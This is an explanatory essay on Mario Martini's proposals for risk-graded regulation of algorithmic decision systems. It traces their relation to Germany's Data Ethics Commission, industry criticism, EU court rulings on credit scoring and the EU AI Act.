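# Mario Martini's influence on German debates about AI regulation, and his critics

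## Who Mario Martini is and how his proposals reached policymakers

Mario Martini is a German professor of public law. Since 2017 he has argued that software that can affect people's fundamental rights should carry legal duties that grow with the risk. When he began, Germany had no statute written specifically for algorithms, and the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence was seven years away. EU law now contains several rules that resemble his proposals. It is hard to establish whether he had much influence on them, because many German lawyers, officials and consumer advocates had similar ideas at the same time.

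In this debate, an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out to solve a problem. Martini is concerned with software that sorts people, such as applicants for a loan or a job. His term "algorithm-based decision process" covers decisions that software makes alone and those it prepares or supports for a human. He deliberately included the preparatory work because data protection law mostly left it out.

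Martini wrote his doctoral thesis on environmental law and qualified as a professor in 2006 with a study of the market as an instrument of state allocation, according to his publisher Duncker & Humblot. He taught in Munich until April 2010 and then held a chair in administrative science and public law at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. From 2016 he also ran the digitalisation programme at the German Research Institute for Public Administration, and he became the institute's deputy director a year later. His main writings on algorithms date from his time in Speyer. In 2024 he moved to a chair in law and digitalisation at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The university dates the appointment to July in *Prof. Mario Martini* but to October on his staff page, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. jur. Mario Martini*. He still leads a research area at the research institute.

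Martini's background in environmental law may partly explain his method. Environmental lawyers usually ask how dangerous an industrial plant is before asking what its operator must do, and Martini approaches software in much the same way.

Martini (2017) described three dangers of algorithms in *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung*, an article in the law journal *JuristenZeitung*. The first is opacity, because people can check whether a decision about them is lawful only if they know and understand the data, steps and weights behind it. The second is discrimination. Software draws conclusions about individuals from group statistics, so someone in Berlin's Neukölln district may get worse credit terms than an equally solvent person in Charlottenburg, and an applicant called Kevin or Mohammed may never get an interview. The third is concentrated power over markets and public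 opinion, since a company with more users has more data, predicts their wishes better and so attracts still more users. Many of his examples came from press reports and other people's case studies, and he conceded near the end that fears of abuse were more widespread than actual violations of the law.

### The texts and who asked for them

Martini presented the article as a summary of interim results from "Algorithm control in the internet of things", a project at Speyer that the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection had funded.

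Much of it is a commentary on gaps in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data since May 2018. Article 22 lets people resist decisions that a machine makes about them with no human involvement. Martini approved of the idea behind the rule, that nobody should become the mere object of a program's decision, but thought the rule covered too little. It has exceptions for consent and contracts, and it does not apply to software that merely supports a human decision. In 2017 he took the view that Article 22 did not apply to credit scoring itself if a person at the bank then made the decision, because the score only prepared for that decision.

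Martini grouped his proposals by when they would apply. Before a program goes into use, he wanted labels, reasons and, for the most sensitive uses, an official test. While it runs, he wanted continuing checks, risk management and logs.

He also addressed redress for people harmed by software, who have difficulty proving their case. A rejected applicant, for example, can hardly show that the software took her sex into account. Martini compared her position with that of a patient suing a doctor, and proposed that courts divide the burden of proof in steps. She would first have to present facts that make it more likely than not that forbidden criteria played a part. The provider would then be liable unless it rebutted this by producing logs or proving adequate supervision. For medical software and care robots, he considered liability without fault, backed by compulsory insurance. Because few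 people go to court over a small harm, he also wanted consumer associations and competitors to be able to act against unlawful software.

Martini had little faith in voluntary pledges, which he thought companies often used as a fig leaf. He based his alternative on company law, which requires listed German companies to declare each year whether they follow the Corporate Governance Code and explain any departures. He proposed that providers of especially sensitive software make the same kind of declaration about an "Algorithmic Responsibility Codex", ideally drafted by a government commission. Providers could be fined for a missing or false declaration.

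Martini seems to have been aware of how such a long list would look. He rejected a general duty to publish source code, asked for lighter treatment of small firms and start-ups, and preferred a single European solution to a German one. The article sets no threshold for the duties. He referred throughout to fields that are "sensitive" for personality rights, but in a footnote left it to the legislature to decide which fields those are and at what point the duties begin.

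Martini's 2019 book from the same project, *Blackbox Algorithmus*, runs to 400 pages and names Michael Kolain and Jan Mysegades as collaborators. Its main addition is a framework that, according to the table of contents, treats algorithms and learning software as a risk technology and uses the older law of risk administration as a blueprint. Martini called for graded risk classes modelled on medical device law. He also called for new consumer aids, including a state-initiated foundation to test how products handle data and a "traffic light" to warn of privacy threats.

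The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), which had an interest in the outcome, commissioned Martini's next text, an expert report titled *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* and dated 1 May 2019 (Martini 2019). He took much of it directly from his earlier article and book. The new part is a catalogue of criteria for deciding which systems should bear which duties. The central test is fundamental-rights sensitivity, meaning how strongly a piece of software can affect people's fundamental rights. He also worked through which of his proposals Germany could enact alone and which needed the EU, so the report fills the gap he had left in 2017.

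The federation published its own position paper, vzbv's *Algorithmenkontrolle* (2019), one day after the date on Martini's report. It covers documentation duties for operators, standardised interfaces and liability, which Martini also discusses. The timing suggests coordination, but it does not show that Martini changed his client's position. An earlier thesis paper, vzbv's *Algorithmische Entscheidungsfindung*, had already set out the problem of opaque automated decisions, and the federation had been making demands about algorithms since at least February 2017, before his article appeared.

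By the time he wrote for the federation, Martini was also a member of the government's Data Ethics Commission. He had joined in July 2018, according to *Prof. Dr. Mario Martini*, a profile from CAIS, a German internet research centre. The Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats had promised the commission in their draft coalition agreement of February 2018, which gave it a year to propose a framework for data policy, algorithms and artificial intelligence. The commission reported in October 2019 and recommended, among many other things, a five-level "criticality pyramid" for sorting systems by their potential for harm.

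Martini's seat on the Commission is the most direct route by which his ideas could have reached policymakers. It gave him access and a share in the result, but it also makes his ideas difficult to trace. He wrote the consumer report while serving on the Commission, and the title page names both his chair and his membership. An idea that appears in both his report of May and the Commission's report of October could have come from him, or it could have come up in the Commission's discussions and gone from there into his report.

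In May 2020 the Bertelsmann Foundation, a private foundation active in public policy, published Martini's working paper *Automatisch erlaubt?*, which examines five uses of algorithmic systems under the law, including French university admissions. The paper applies legal standards to concrete cases more than it proposes new ones, a change from his earlier work. Martini also edits a commentary on the AI Act with Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna who had co-chaired the Data Ethics Commission.

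The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, was proposed by the European Commission in April 2021 and adopted in 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. It prohibits a few practices, imposes detailed requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, adds some transparency duties for others such as chatbots, and leaves most software alone. In Germany a commentary explains a statute article by article, and judges and officials consult it when the wording is unclear. If Martini influences the law through this book, he does so by interpreting rules that others have enacted, which is different from having inspired them.

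### What would count as influence

The plainest evidence of influence is a later author citing Martini where she adopts an idea. The citation shows that she has read him and connects the idea with him. But German legal scholars footnote generously, and she may have held the view already.

If a policy paper does not cite Martini but makes a proposal that first appeared in his work, the proposal may well have come from him. Showing this requires ruling out earlier sources, and ideas as general as "test dangerous software first" usually have some. The most convincing evidence would be a reference to his work by the people who drafted a legal text, for example in an explanatory memorandum. A lack of such references proves little, at least for EU regulations, whose recitals do not cite scholars.

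In a 2017 article, Martini called his proposed official test of sensitive software an "Algorithmen-TÜV", after the inspection bodies that test German cars for roadworthiness. He did not invent the phrase. He cited a newspaper piece from August of that year, alongside earlier work of his own, and Heiko Maas, then justice minister, had called for an Algorithmen-TÜV in 2015. The Justice Ministry also funded Martini's project, so he may just as well have got the idea from politicians as given it to them.

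This history comes from a footnote in *Algorithmic Accountability* (Busch 2018), the most useful early source on how Martini's work was received. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, wrote the report for a research project on big data, with funding from the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. He finished it only months after the *JuristenZeitung* article appeared and drew on the article a good deal.

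Busch drew explicitly on Martini when he recommended that operators label algorithmic decision processes, at least in sensitive areas. He cited Martini and, like him, called the label a "first building block". His footnote also cites a vzbv paper of December 2017, listed before Martini. Busch was less sure than Martini that labels would work. He reasoned that people say they value privacy but decline to pay for it, so they might ignore the notice. He thought it could still prompt consumer associations to investigate.

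Busch cited Martini again on prior approval of especially dangerous systems, alongside an American proposal for a regulator for algorithms modelled on drug regulation. On a "comply or explain" code of conduct, he noted in a footnote that Martini had already suggested something similar. This is the clearest link to Martini, because Busch explicitly acknowledged the earlier suggestion and named no other source for applying this company-law model to algorithms.

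Control algorithms, meaning software that checks another system's results for anomalies such as discrimination, are weaker evidence of Martini's influence. Busch recommended them under the same name but cited the computer scientist Katharina Zweig and American research on auditing. He probably knew Martini's proposal, since he cited Martini in the same passage on the need to examine training data. But he didn't cite him for control algorithms, so it is safer to treat the similarity as a resemblance.

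Martini and Busch both opposed forcing companies to reveal their source code, and both recognised that complex learning systems are hard to explain. They disagreed about the value of requiring reasons. Martini concluded that a technical difficulty need not excuse anyone from a legal duty, and proposed a duty to give reasons to counter opacity. Busch doubted that explanations would help people much even where engineers could produce them, because research on short, standardised privacy notices had found little gain in understanding. His text does not justify listing him as a supporter of the duty Martini proposed.

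They also disagreed about discrimination law. Martini had considered extending Germany's General Equal Treatment Act to unequal treatment between private parties that results from algorithmic data analysis. Busch saw no need for a "digital" version because he thought the act already applied to software. He thought the practical problems lay in enforcement, since a consumer association has trouble noticing that anything is wrong if every customer sees a different price or advertisement. He preferred cautiously extending existing supervisory powers to passing a broad algorithm statute.

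Busch also suggested before Martini that the EU's medical devices regulation, with its graded risk classes, could serve as a model for regulating algorithms in general. Martini's 2017 article proposed duties that rise with risk, but no such classes. He called for them in his 2019 book, using the same model. Martini knew Busch's report by then, since he had listed it in the vzbv study among the contributions to what he called an intensive discussion, but this does not show that Busch was his source.

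## Risk thresholds and the charge of overregulation

Martini's 2019 report for the consumer federation vzbv devotes a long chapter to when the duties he proposed should apply. Martini rejected what he called the lawnmower method, under which every firm that uses an algorithm would face the same rules. He argued that compliance could cost so much that some learning or networked systems would no longer be profitable, so he wanted the law to intervene only where a use is dangerous enough to justify the expense. Much of the later dispute, including the digital industry's complaint about overregulation, is about how to identify those uses.

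### Choosing the criteria

Martini thought a company's size was a poor measure of how dangerous its software is, although size would be the simplest threshold and had precedents. The GDPR exempts many firms with fewer than 250 employees from keeping a record of their data processing, and German merger control starts at a turnover of 500 million euros. The number of employees shows how many people would lose their jobs if the firm closed, but not how much data it processes or how sensitive the data are. Turnover gives at least some indication of market reach, but Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that exploited Facebook data for political campaigns, had shown that a company can threaten the privacy of a whole population without billions in revenue. Martini accepted a turnover threshold mainly to spare small firms.

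The number of people affected is a better guide, and French law already imposed stricter rules on platforms with more than five million visitors a month. But this number is also misleading on its own. A calculator app can have millions of users without endangering their rights, while a robot that helps workers move chemicals could do far more damage with only 80 units in use.

Martini therefore made fundamental-rights sensitivity the central test, for constitutional reasons. The state has a duty to protect the people whom software affects, but software companies also have rights, such as property and the freedom to pursue a trade. The more a program intrudes on protected areas of someone's life, the more easily the state can justify restricting the company. Martini's model was the law on medicines, which allows some products on open sale, restricts others to pharmacies and requires a prescription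 for the rest. However, medicines law sorts products by their active ingredient, and software has no equivalent.

He put several criteria in its place. He defined risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. Severity depends partly on the kind of harm. Discrimination counts heavily, as does damage that is hard to undo, such as identity theft or a ruined reputation. Severity also depends on how many people the software affects, how much data it combines and for how long, and whether it touches rights beyond data protection, such as life or free speech. Data about health, religion or sexual orientation are a strong sign that a use needs regulation, and data about children deserve special protection.

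Martini took a further criterion for deciding which software needs regulation from a Federal Constitutional Court decision on football stadium bans. The court held that a private body may have to respect other people's fundamental rights if it can exclude them from an important part of social life and they have no equivalent alternative. Martini therefore saw less need for regulation where a working market offers consumers plenty of alternatives.

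Martini admitted that a phrase like "important areas of life" would leave companies and authorities unsure whether a rule applied to them. He thought too many factors were relevant for any simple dividing line to work, so he proposed that lawmakers weigh them in advance and list the covered and exempt uses.

### Credit scoring, step by step

The system starts with a list of exempt software, which has so little effect on fundamental rights that it needs no extra control. For everything else, a state body estimates the risk of typical uses and rates their sensitivity as high, considerable or low. Operators in the low category might not have to publish a full impact assessment, keep logs or give the authorities a technical interface. For the high category, Martini suggested certification or an external audit, permanent access for the supervisor and a duty to give reasons. He did not specify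 the duties for the middle category.

An operator can then earn a lower class by reducing the risk, for example by anonymising or pseudonymising much of the data, using synthetic data, encrypting data strongly or avoiding especially sensitive categories of data. Voluntary openness can also count. The operator has to show that it deserves the lower class, which takes effect only once the supervisory authority has confirmed it. Martini also wanted noticeable penalties for companies that underrate their own risk deliberately or through gross negligence.

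The table at the end of his report does not include credit scoring among its eleven model uses, but his text gives enough information to classify it. A credit agency calculates how likely a person is to pay their debts. A bad rating from SCHUFA, the dominant German agency, can make it very difficult or impossible to open a bank account, get a mobile phone contract or rent a flat. Scoring would therefore not be on the exempt list. It would probably fall into the high class, because it affects many people, they cannot avoid it, and something as trivial as a shared name can cause an error. To move to a lower class, the agency could pseudonymise its data, publish anonymised comparison groups or check more often than the law requires whether its data put some groups at a disadvantage.

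The example also shows a weakness, because most of the measures on Martini's list protect privacy, whereas scoring was put in the high class mainly because it can exclude people. A score based on pseudonymised data can still prevent someone from getting a flat. Martini did require that the measures considerably reduce the effect on fundamental rights, so an authority could refuse the downgrade, but an agency with good encryption and an unfair formula could still argue for it. The labels are also not quite consistent, since successful measures lower a system from "high" to "normal" sensitivity, and "normal" is not one of the three classes.

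Martini again drew on environmental law to settle who should write the lists. In Germany, a government ordinance names the industrial plants that need a permit, and a similar ordinance could name the software in each risk class. The constitution does not allow parliament to hand this power to a private panel of experts, though such a panel may advise. At EU level, the European Commission could list the software through delegated acts, which supplement or amend a law within limits that the law sets. Martini would let companies classify their own software only where the foreseeable risks are small.

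### The criticality pyramid and where it came from

The criticality pyramid of the Data Ethics Commission, in German the Datenethikkommission, rests on much the same factors. Like Martini, the Commission combined the likelihood of harm with its severity, and it too counted the number of people affected, market power and whether the effects can be reversed. But Martini had competition. The computer scientists Krafft and Zweig (2019), in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, had proposed a graded scheme of their own, also for vzbv. Their study bears the date 22 January, more than three months before his. The levels correspond only roughly:

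| Data Ethics Commission | Krafft and Zweig | Martini |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, little or no potential for harm: no special measures | Class 0: no technical requirements | Exempt list |
| Level 2, some potential: for example transparency duties, a published risk assessment, later checks | Class 1: constant monitoring of the system from outside | Low sensitivity: reduced duties |
| Level 3, regular or significant potential: possibly approval before use as well | Class 2: a check of the system's goals | Considerable sensitivity: duties left open |
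| Level 4, serious potential: also a live interface for supervisors | Class 3: only systems that people can follow | High sensitivity: certification or audit, live interface, duty to give reasons |
| Level 5, unacceptable potential: full or partial ban | Class 4: no algorithmic decision systems | No equivalent |

The pyramid is closer to Krafft and Zweig's scheme than to Martini's. Both have five levels and end in a ban, which his outline lacks. The Data Ethics Commission wanted the assessment to cover the whole "socio-technical system", including everyone who builds and uses it. Krafft and Zweig likewise insisted on judging software together with the people and institutions around it, and gave the example of airline seating. A survey had found that 35 percent of Ryanair passengers who would not pay extra sat apart from their group, against an average of 18 percent. Splitting up groups is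 an annoyance, but it may also be dangerous. According to a study by the Royal Aeronautical Society, separated family members head for each other in an evacuation and may block the escape routes.

None of this proves that the Commission copied Krafft and Zweig. The general idea was already circulating at vzbv, whose 2017 thesis paper asked for measures to be proportionate and whose May 2019 position paper had a chapter on "risk checks". There is also no sign that Martini took his risk classes from the two computer scientists, since his bibliography has no entry under Krafft. The Commission also worked as a group. According to FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), a magazine for computer professionals, the Commission met every month for at least two days and went through drafts and proposed recommendations intensively. A similar shape is not enough evidence to credit any one member with the pyramid.

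The evidence of Martini's influence is better for other recommendations. Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* counts 75 recommendations in the full report, and at least two contain wording almost identical to his. One is that lawmakers should require minimum technical and mathematical guarantees of quality from operators. It also calls for standards on how a system's data relate to its results, in a phrase that matches fourteen consecutive German words in Martini's report of May 2019. He cited his own book, *Blackbox Algorithmus*, for that passage. He is the most likely author of the sentence, though he could have written it for the Commission first, because he was already a member when the book appeared.

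The other match concerns the General Equal Treatment Act, Germany's anti-discrimination law, which covers work, education, social benefits and everyday mass transactions. Martini had considered a wider version in 2017. In his 2019 report, he suggested wording that would extend the Act to all unequal treatment resulting from "algorithm-based" data analysis or an automated decision procedure. The Data Ethics Commission called such an extension worth considering and used the same words, except that it wrote "automated" instead of "algorithm-based".

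By then Martini had become more cautious. He pointed to the Act's history of abusive compensation claims and proposed a narrower alternative that would add only particular areas, such as consumer contracts that depend on a score, or particular methods, such as face recognition. The Commission kept the broad version. Busch had also opposed an extension, but for a different reason, so he probably did not change Martini's mind. Germany could have extended the Act on its own, because the EU's anti-discrimination directives allow member states to go further.

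### Bitkom and the drinks machine

On 23 October 2019, the day the Commission presented its report, the digital industry's association Bitkom (2019) warned of "Regulierungswut", a mania for regulation. In its detailed response of 2 April 2020, *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), Bitkom praised many of the recommendations on data but accused the Commission of treating algorithms as risky in general. It argued that Germany would not build trust in digital technology by attributing a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine, and that general regulation on this basis would produce bureaucracy that helped nobody.

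This criticism is unfair to the Commission, which had used the drinks machine as an example of software that needs no special rules. Bitkom acknowledged this later in the same paper. It also argued, more convincingly, that if a drinks machine marks the harmless end of the scale, a company may well wonder whether anything more dangerous needs supervision. The Commission gave some grounds for this worry with its next example. It placed online prices that change with supply and demand above the threshold, even when they aren't personalised, because they might conceal discrimination.

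Christiane Wendehorst, who had co-chaired the Commission, continued to stress the pyramid's large "green area". In her talk slides, *Datenethikkommission revisited* (Wendehorst, 2024), she also noted that a catalogue of criteria would determine a system's level and that others could check the result. But companies cannot tell from the size of the green area which software belongs in it. Bitkom had rightly asked for more examples for this reason.

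Bitkom also found the levels too vague to apply. It asked how anyone was supposed to distinguish "some" potential for harm from "regular or significant" or "serious" potential, and found the line between levels 3 and 4 especially hard to draw. Developers often build an algorithm for one purpose, adapt it for another and then combine it with other software, so a fixed label may soon be out of date. The Commission's definition of potential harm includes likelihood, so Bitkom was mistaken when it complained that the Commission ignored how likely the harm was.

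Bitkom also wanted regulators to compare software with what would happen without it, because people make mistakes and discriminate too. Martini's criteria cover the harm that software might do but do not include this comparison. A scoring formula that wrongly rejects some applicants could still make better decisions than the bank clerk it replaces.

Other German experts also addressed the problem of context. *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen*, a white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel from the expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, reviewed existing concepts of criticality and covered users' intentions and the setting of use in its chapter on risks. The legal scholar Spiecker gen. Döhmann wrote that people usually cannot understand algorithmic systems with school knowledge and a quick look, so understanding them becomes a task for specialists. This makes it harder to answer Bitkom's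 question of who is to do the sorting, especially for a small firm without such specialists.

Martini had anticipated part of the criticism. Nearly a year before Bitkom's paper, he wrote that he did not want lawmakers to adopt all his instruments together, but to treat them as a toolbox and take whatever suited the case. As in 2017, he wanted the law to go easier on smaller companies, and he also mentioned non-profit associations. He proposed a kind of reverse impact assessment as well. Once a system reaches the threshold, the authority should weigh the provider's costs, the practical difficulties for start-ups and the danger to trade secrets before it insists on a duty.

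Martini had also said who should assess the risk. A state body would assess typical uses, and ordinances would set out the details. The toolbox remark answers the charge of vagueness less well, because under Martini's system companies can't know which tools the state will use on them until someone writes the lists. He had more or less conceded this when he called setting the thresholds one of the most delicate tasks in regulating algorithms.

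Bitkom's own alternative has similar gaps. It would expressly permit harmless uses and ban dangerous ones, preferably with a date for reviewing the ban. Uses in the grey area between them would be allowed if the operator takes adequate protective measures, but somebody would still have to decide where that area begins. Companies that also follow a code of conduct for their sector would be as free as those with harmless uses. This treatment of the grey area is close to Martini's downgrade for operators who reduce their risk.

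### From the pyramid to the AI Act

The consumer advocacy group vzbv's *Evaluierung*, dated 29 April 2020, examined what the German government and the European Commission had done with the recommendations after six months, a year before the EU proposed its AI Act. In 2024, Wendehorst connected the EU's Data Governance Act and the European and national data spaces with the recommendations. She marked the proposed changes to civil law as not carried out, and judged that the EU's Data Act, among other measures, departed from the recommendation to proceed carefully.

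For algorithms, the Data Ethics Commission's main recommendation was an EU regulation with general rules for all sectors, graded by criticality. The AI Act largely fits that description, but it covers only AI systems, and the Data Ethics Commission had meant all algorithmic systems. Bitkom had wanted separate rules for each sector. Martini had also argued for European rules, partly because the GDPR left Germany little room for its own and partly because companies could move to a more lenient member state.

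The Act's classes are simpler than the pyramid. Its prohibited practices correspond to level 5. Its high-risk class roughly covers levels 3 and 4, which removes the boundary that Bitkom found hardest to draw. Level 2 has no real counterpart, because the Act's transparency duties depend on the type of use and can also apply to high-risk systems.

Credit scoring is high-risk under the Act, except where its purpose is to detect financial fraud. An annex lists it alongside uses in hiring, education, policing, the courts, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Martini's 2019 list of sectors that might need stricter rules includes many of the same areas but is longer, adding car and household insurance, voice assistants, smart-home devices and rating portals, none of which the annex lists as such. He offered these only as candidates, but if the EU had adopted his whole list, more everyday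 products would have faced strict rules, so Bitkom's worry about overregulation has some force against Martini too.

The Act also lets providers take a listed use out of the high-risk class by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because the system only prepares an assessment. Martini had wanted the law to cover preparatory software, and he would have let an authority decide whether a system belonged in a lower class, whereas under the Act providers make and document that judgment themselves. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption. A credit agency therefore stays in the high-risk class however well it protects its data, while under Martini's system it could at least apply for a lower one.

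The European Commission can amend the Act's list of high-risk uses by delegated act, and in this respect the Act does resemble Martini's proposal. But delegated acts are a standard tool of EU law, so the similarity is not evidence of influence.

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and in 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's rules. Under the Commission's proposed timetable, the duties might not bind credit agencies until more than eight years after Martini's report for vzbv.

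## Duties to label and explain automated decisions

Credit scoring, which would probably fall into the highest of Martini's risk classes, illustrates his transparency duties. Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application because a credit agency gave her a poor score. She may want to know whether software assessed her, how that software works in general, and why it gave her this result. Martini treated answering each question as a separate duty. A company can meet the first two duties before it looks at her case, but it can give reasons only afterwards. She probably needs the reasons most, because a general description of a scoring formula does not show her what counted against her.

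### Symbols and a package leaflet

The GDPR already required companies to announce automated decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". As Martini read it, these duties covered only decisions in which no human has a real say. He wanted to extend both to all software that is sensitive for fundamental rights, even if it only supports a human decision. His examples included lending based on scores and social networks that sort users into personality types. He thought the case for this was even stronger where people have no choice, as with Austria's plan to use scoring software in deciding which unemployed people get career support. Financial law offered a precedent, since it already required labels for algorithmic trading, and the EU rules also covered software that left part of the work on an order to a person.

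In 2017 Martini worried that a label would only add another unread paragraph to the privacy notice, so he asked for symbols that people could understand at a glance. The GDPR allows standard icons but does not require companies to use them. His 2019 report proposed making them compulsory and included draft wording for the wider duty to inform. He also considered a traffic-light scheme, modelled on energy labels and restaurant hygiene ratings, to show consumers that a system has, for example, "high sensitivity". The Data Ethics Commission later recommended compulsory labels from level 2 of its pyramid upwards. Busch and vzbv had also asked for labels, so Martini was at most one of several sources for this recommendation.

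In 2017, Martini proposed that automated decisions come with a "digital package leaflet", like the one that comes with medicines. It would explain in simple language how a decision was reached, including the comparison groups, parameters and principles behind it in the individual case. Applicants should normally also see the personal data used, so that they could check it for mistakes. Ideally, programmers would build the explanation into the software from the start. The explanation would have to be more detailed where the risk of discrimination was greater.

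Naming the explanation after a medicine leaflet is a little misleading, because every buyer gets the same leaflet, while Martini wanted each explanation to cover one person's result. His legal model was the rule that German authorities must give reasons for their decisions.

Martini proposed stricter duties for services such as Google News and Facebook's news feed, because they influence public opinion. Above a certain size, they would have to tell the public how they select and rank news. They would also be fined if they failed to disclose business ties that might give them a reason to rank some content lower. He did not want to require them to carry a balance of opinions, since people use these services to get a selection that suits them.

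Martini had practical as well as commercial reasons for not requiring everyone to disclose their source code. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Its program code does not specify or show the patterns it has learned, so reading the code would not tell the applicant much.

### Why software should owe reasons when a banker does not

In private law, people can generally refuse a contract without saying why. Even the General Equal Treatment Act does not strictly require companies to justify their decisions. Martini saw no reason to change this merely because a company uses a computer. He therefore thought a duty to give reasons needed a special justification, which he found in the way software makes mistakes.

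Software finds correlations, or features that tend to occur together, but cannot determine whether one causes the other. In 2017, Martini gave the example that teenagers eat a lot of chocolate and often have acne, which does not prove that chocolate causes acne. The same weakness can prevent a solvent borrower in Neukölln from getting a fair loan. Software also makes mistakes that people would not make and do not expect. Where such mistakes can occur in decisions that seriously affect someone's rights, Martini considered a duty to give reasons appropriate, especially if the decision has legal effect. He cited an article by Thomas Hoeren and Maurice Niehoff (2018) in support.

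This is only partly convincing. Banks and insurers relied on group statistics long before machine learning, and a loan officer who distrusts a neighbourhood is also reasoning from a correlation. Martini's wording also limits the duty to cases in which the risk of a false conclusion has become real, but an applicant can't know whether hers is such a case until she has seen the reasons. The duty makes more sense if lawmakers attach it in advance to types of use, such as credit scoring, as his risk classes would allow.

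Scale may be a better argument. Andrea Linhart (2023), in *Information aus der Blackbox*, a doctoral thesis on neural networks and trade secrets, cites Martini's book for the point that software has far more power than any single human decision-maker because it handles so many cases. A prejudiced loan officer harms the customers of one branch, but a faulty score can count against someone at every bank. Linhart has worked at the Federal Ministry of Justice since 2020 and draws on Martini throughout her chapter on transparency. She wrote the thesis in a personal capacity, so it shows that an official read him closely, but not that the ministry followed him.

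Even where the duty applies, Martini would not require a company to reveal trade secrets, especially source code, or personal data about other people, such as the members of a comparison group.

### The rejected applicant under Martini's reading of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people only from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Martini did not regard a credit score as a decision, so on his reading the credit agency would owe the applicant nothing under the article. The bank would owe her something only if its own decision was automated, which for Martini included cases where an employee merely signed off on the computer's result.

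If a bank employee made their own decision, the customer could demand a copy of the personal data the credit agency had used and have errors corrected. But in Martini's view, she had no general right to see the conclusions that software had drawn from those data, and no right to reasons for the decision.

Supporters of a "right to explanation" relied partly on recital 71 of the GDPR, which mentions an explanation of the decision. Martini replied that recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, cannot create duties by themselves. He also read the recital narrowly, taking its reference to a decision reached "after such assessment" to mean that a company owes an explanation only to someone who has first presented her side.

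Many scholars agreed with Martini that the GDPR does not contain this right. Linhart lists Thomas Wischmeyer (2018), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi among them, and Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé among their opponents. Ruth Janal, in Frauke Rostalski's edited volume *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), also found that the GDPR gives no right to source code, training data or reasons.

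In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim for SCHUFA's scoring formula. The statute then in force required agencies to explain scores individually and in terms anyone could understand, but the court protected the weights and the comparison groups as trade secrets, as Linhart recounts. Martini wanted his package leaflet to cover comparison groups and also wanted to protect trade secrets, but on the court's view he could not do both.

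### SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet and Article 86

The EU Court of Justice rejected much of this reading in two judgments. The first, SCHUFA (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023, concerned almost exactly the case of the rejected applicant. A lender refused the claimant a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but would not say which data it had used or how it had weighted them. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe no explanation, having supposedly decided nothing, and the lender could not give one without knowing the formula.

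Martini's statement that scoring as such falls outside Article 22 is therefore no longer correct when the score largely determines the bank's decision, though it still holds when the bank gives the score little weight. His rule about rubber-stamping addressed the same danger, but it would have placed the duty to explain on the bank, which has less information to give.

In 2017 Martini argued that section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, Germany's statutory rule on scoring, breached EU law. Article 22 allows member states to permit some automated decisions by statute, but he thought it did not allow them to regulate scores, because scores were not decisions. In its judgment, the Court rejected that premise but did not uphold section 31. It noted that the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the case, seriously doubted that the section complied with EU law, and left that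 court to decide.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, is harder to reconcile with Martini's view that the GDPR contains no general duty to explain individual results. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, since most people could not follow either. An explanation of how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

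This is close in substance to Martini's package leaflet. He too had wanted plain language and the principles behind the individual result, and thought authorities could examine secrets in confidence. There is no sign that the Court took any of this from him. Its judgments do not cite legal scholars, and others, unlike Martini, had argued for a right to explanation based on the GDPR itself. If the Court is right, the GDPR has since 2018 given people subject to automated decisions much of what Martini thought lawmakers still needed to give them.

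The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a human makes the final decision. The European Commission's 2021 draft contained no such right. In the same volume as Janal, Gerrit Hornung complained that the draft intended its detailed information for the "user", which in the loan example is the bank, and gave consumers no legal remedies of their own. The European Parliament proposed the right in 2023, and it became Article 86. For most listed high-risk systems, it covers decisions that rest on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected can ask whoever uses the system for clear and meaningful explanations of its role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 26 also requires users of listed high-risk systems to tell people when such a system makes or assists in decisions about them. This is the closest EU law comes to the labelling duty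 Martini wanted, although it does not prescribe a symbol.

The applicant now has a claim against the credit agency under the GDPR if the bank relied heavily on her score. If it did not, she may have a claim against the bank under Article 86 of the AI Act. But the Act covers only AI systems, and Linhart notes that credit scoring still mostly uses older statistical methods, which may not all count as AI.

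Under Martini's proposal, the applicant would have seen a symbol when she applied and could have read how the scoring worked. After the rejection, she would have received the reasons for it. One clear advantage over the present law is that she would not have to find out how much weight the bank gave the score, which only the bank knows.

### Whether explanations are any use

Martini did not think technical difficulty made the duty legally impossible, although he conceded in 2017 that even a neural network's developers often can't say why it reached a decision. His evidence of technical progress was thin, consisting of an article from *Zeit Online* and another from an engineering company's website. A year later Erich Schweighofer, Christoph Sorge and their co-authors, writing for the government's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs, judged methods for making the predictions of large neural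 networks visible "not ripe for mandatory application", in a passage that Linhart quotes.

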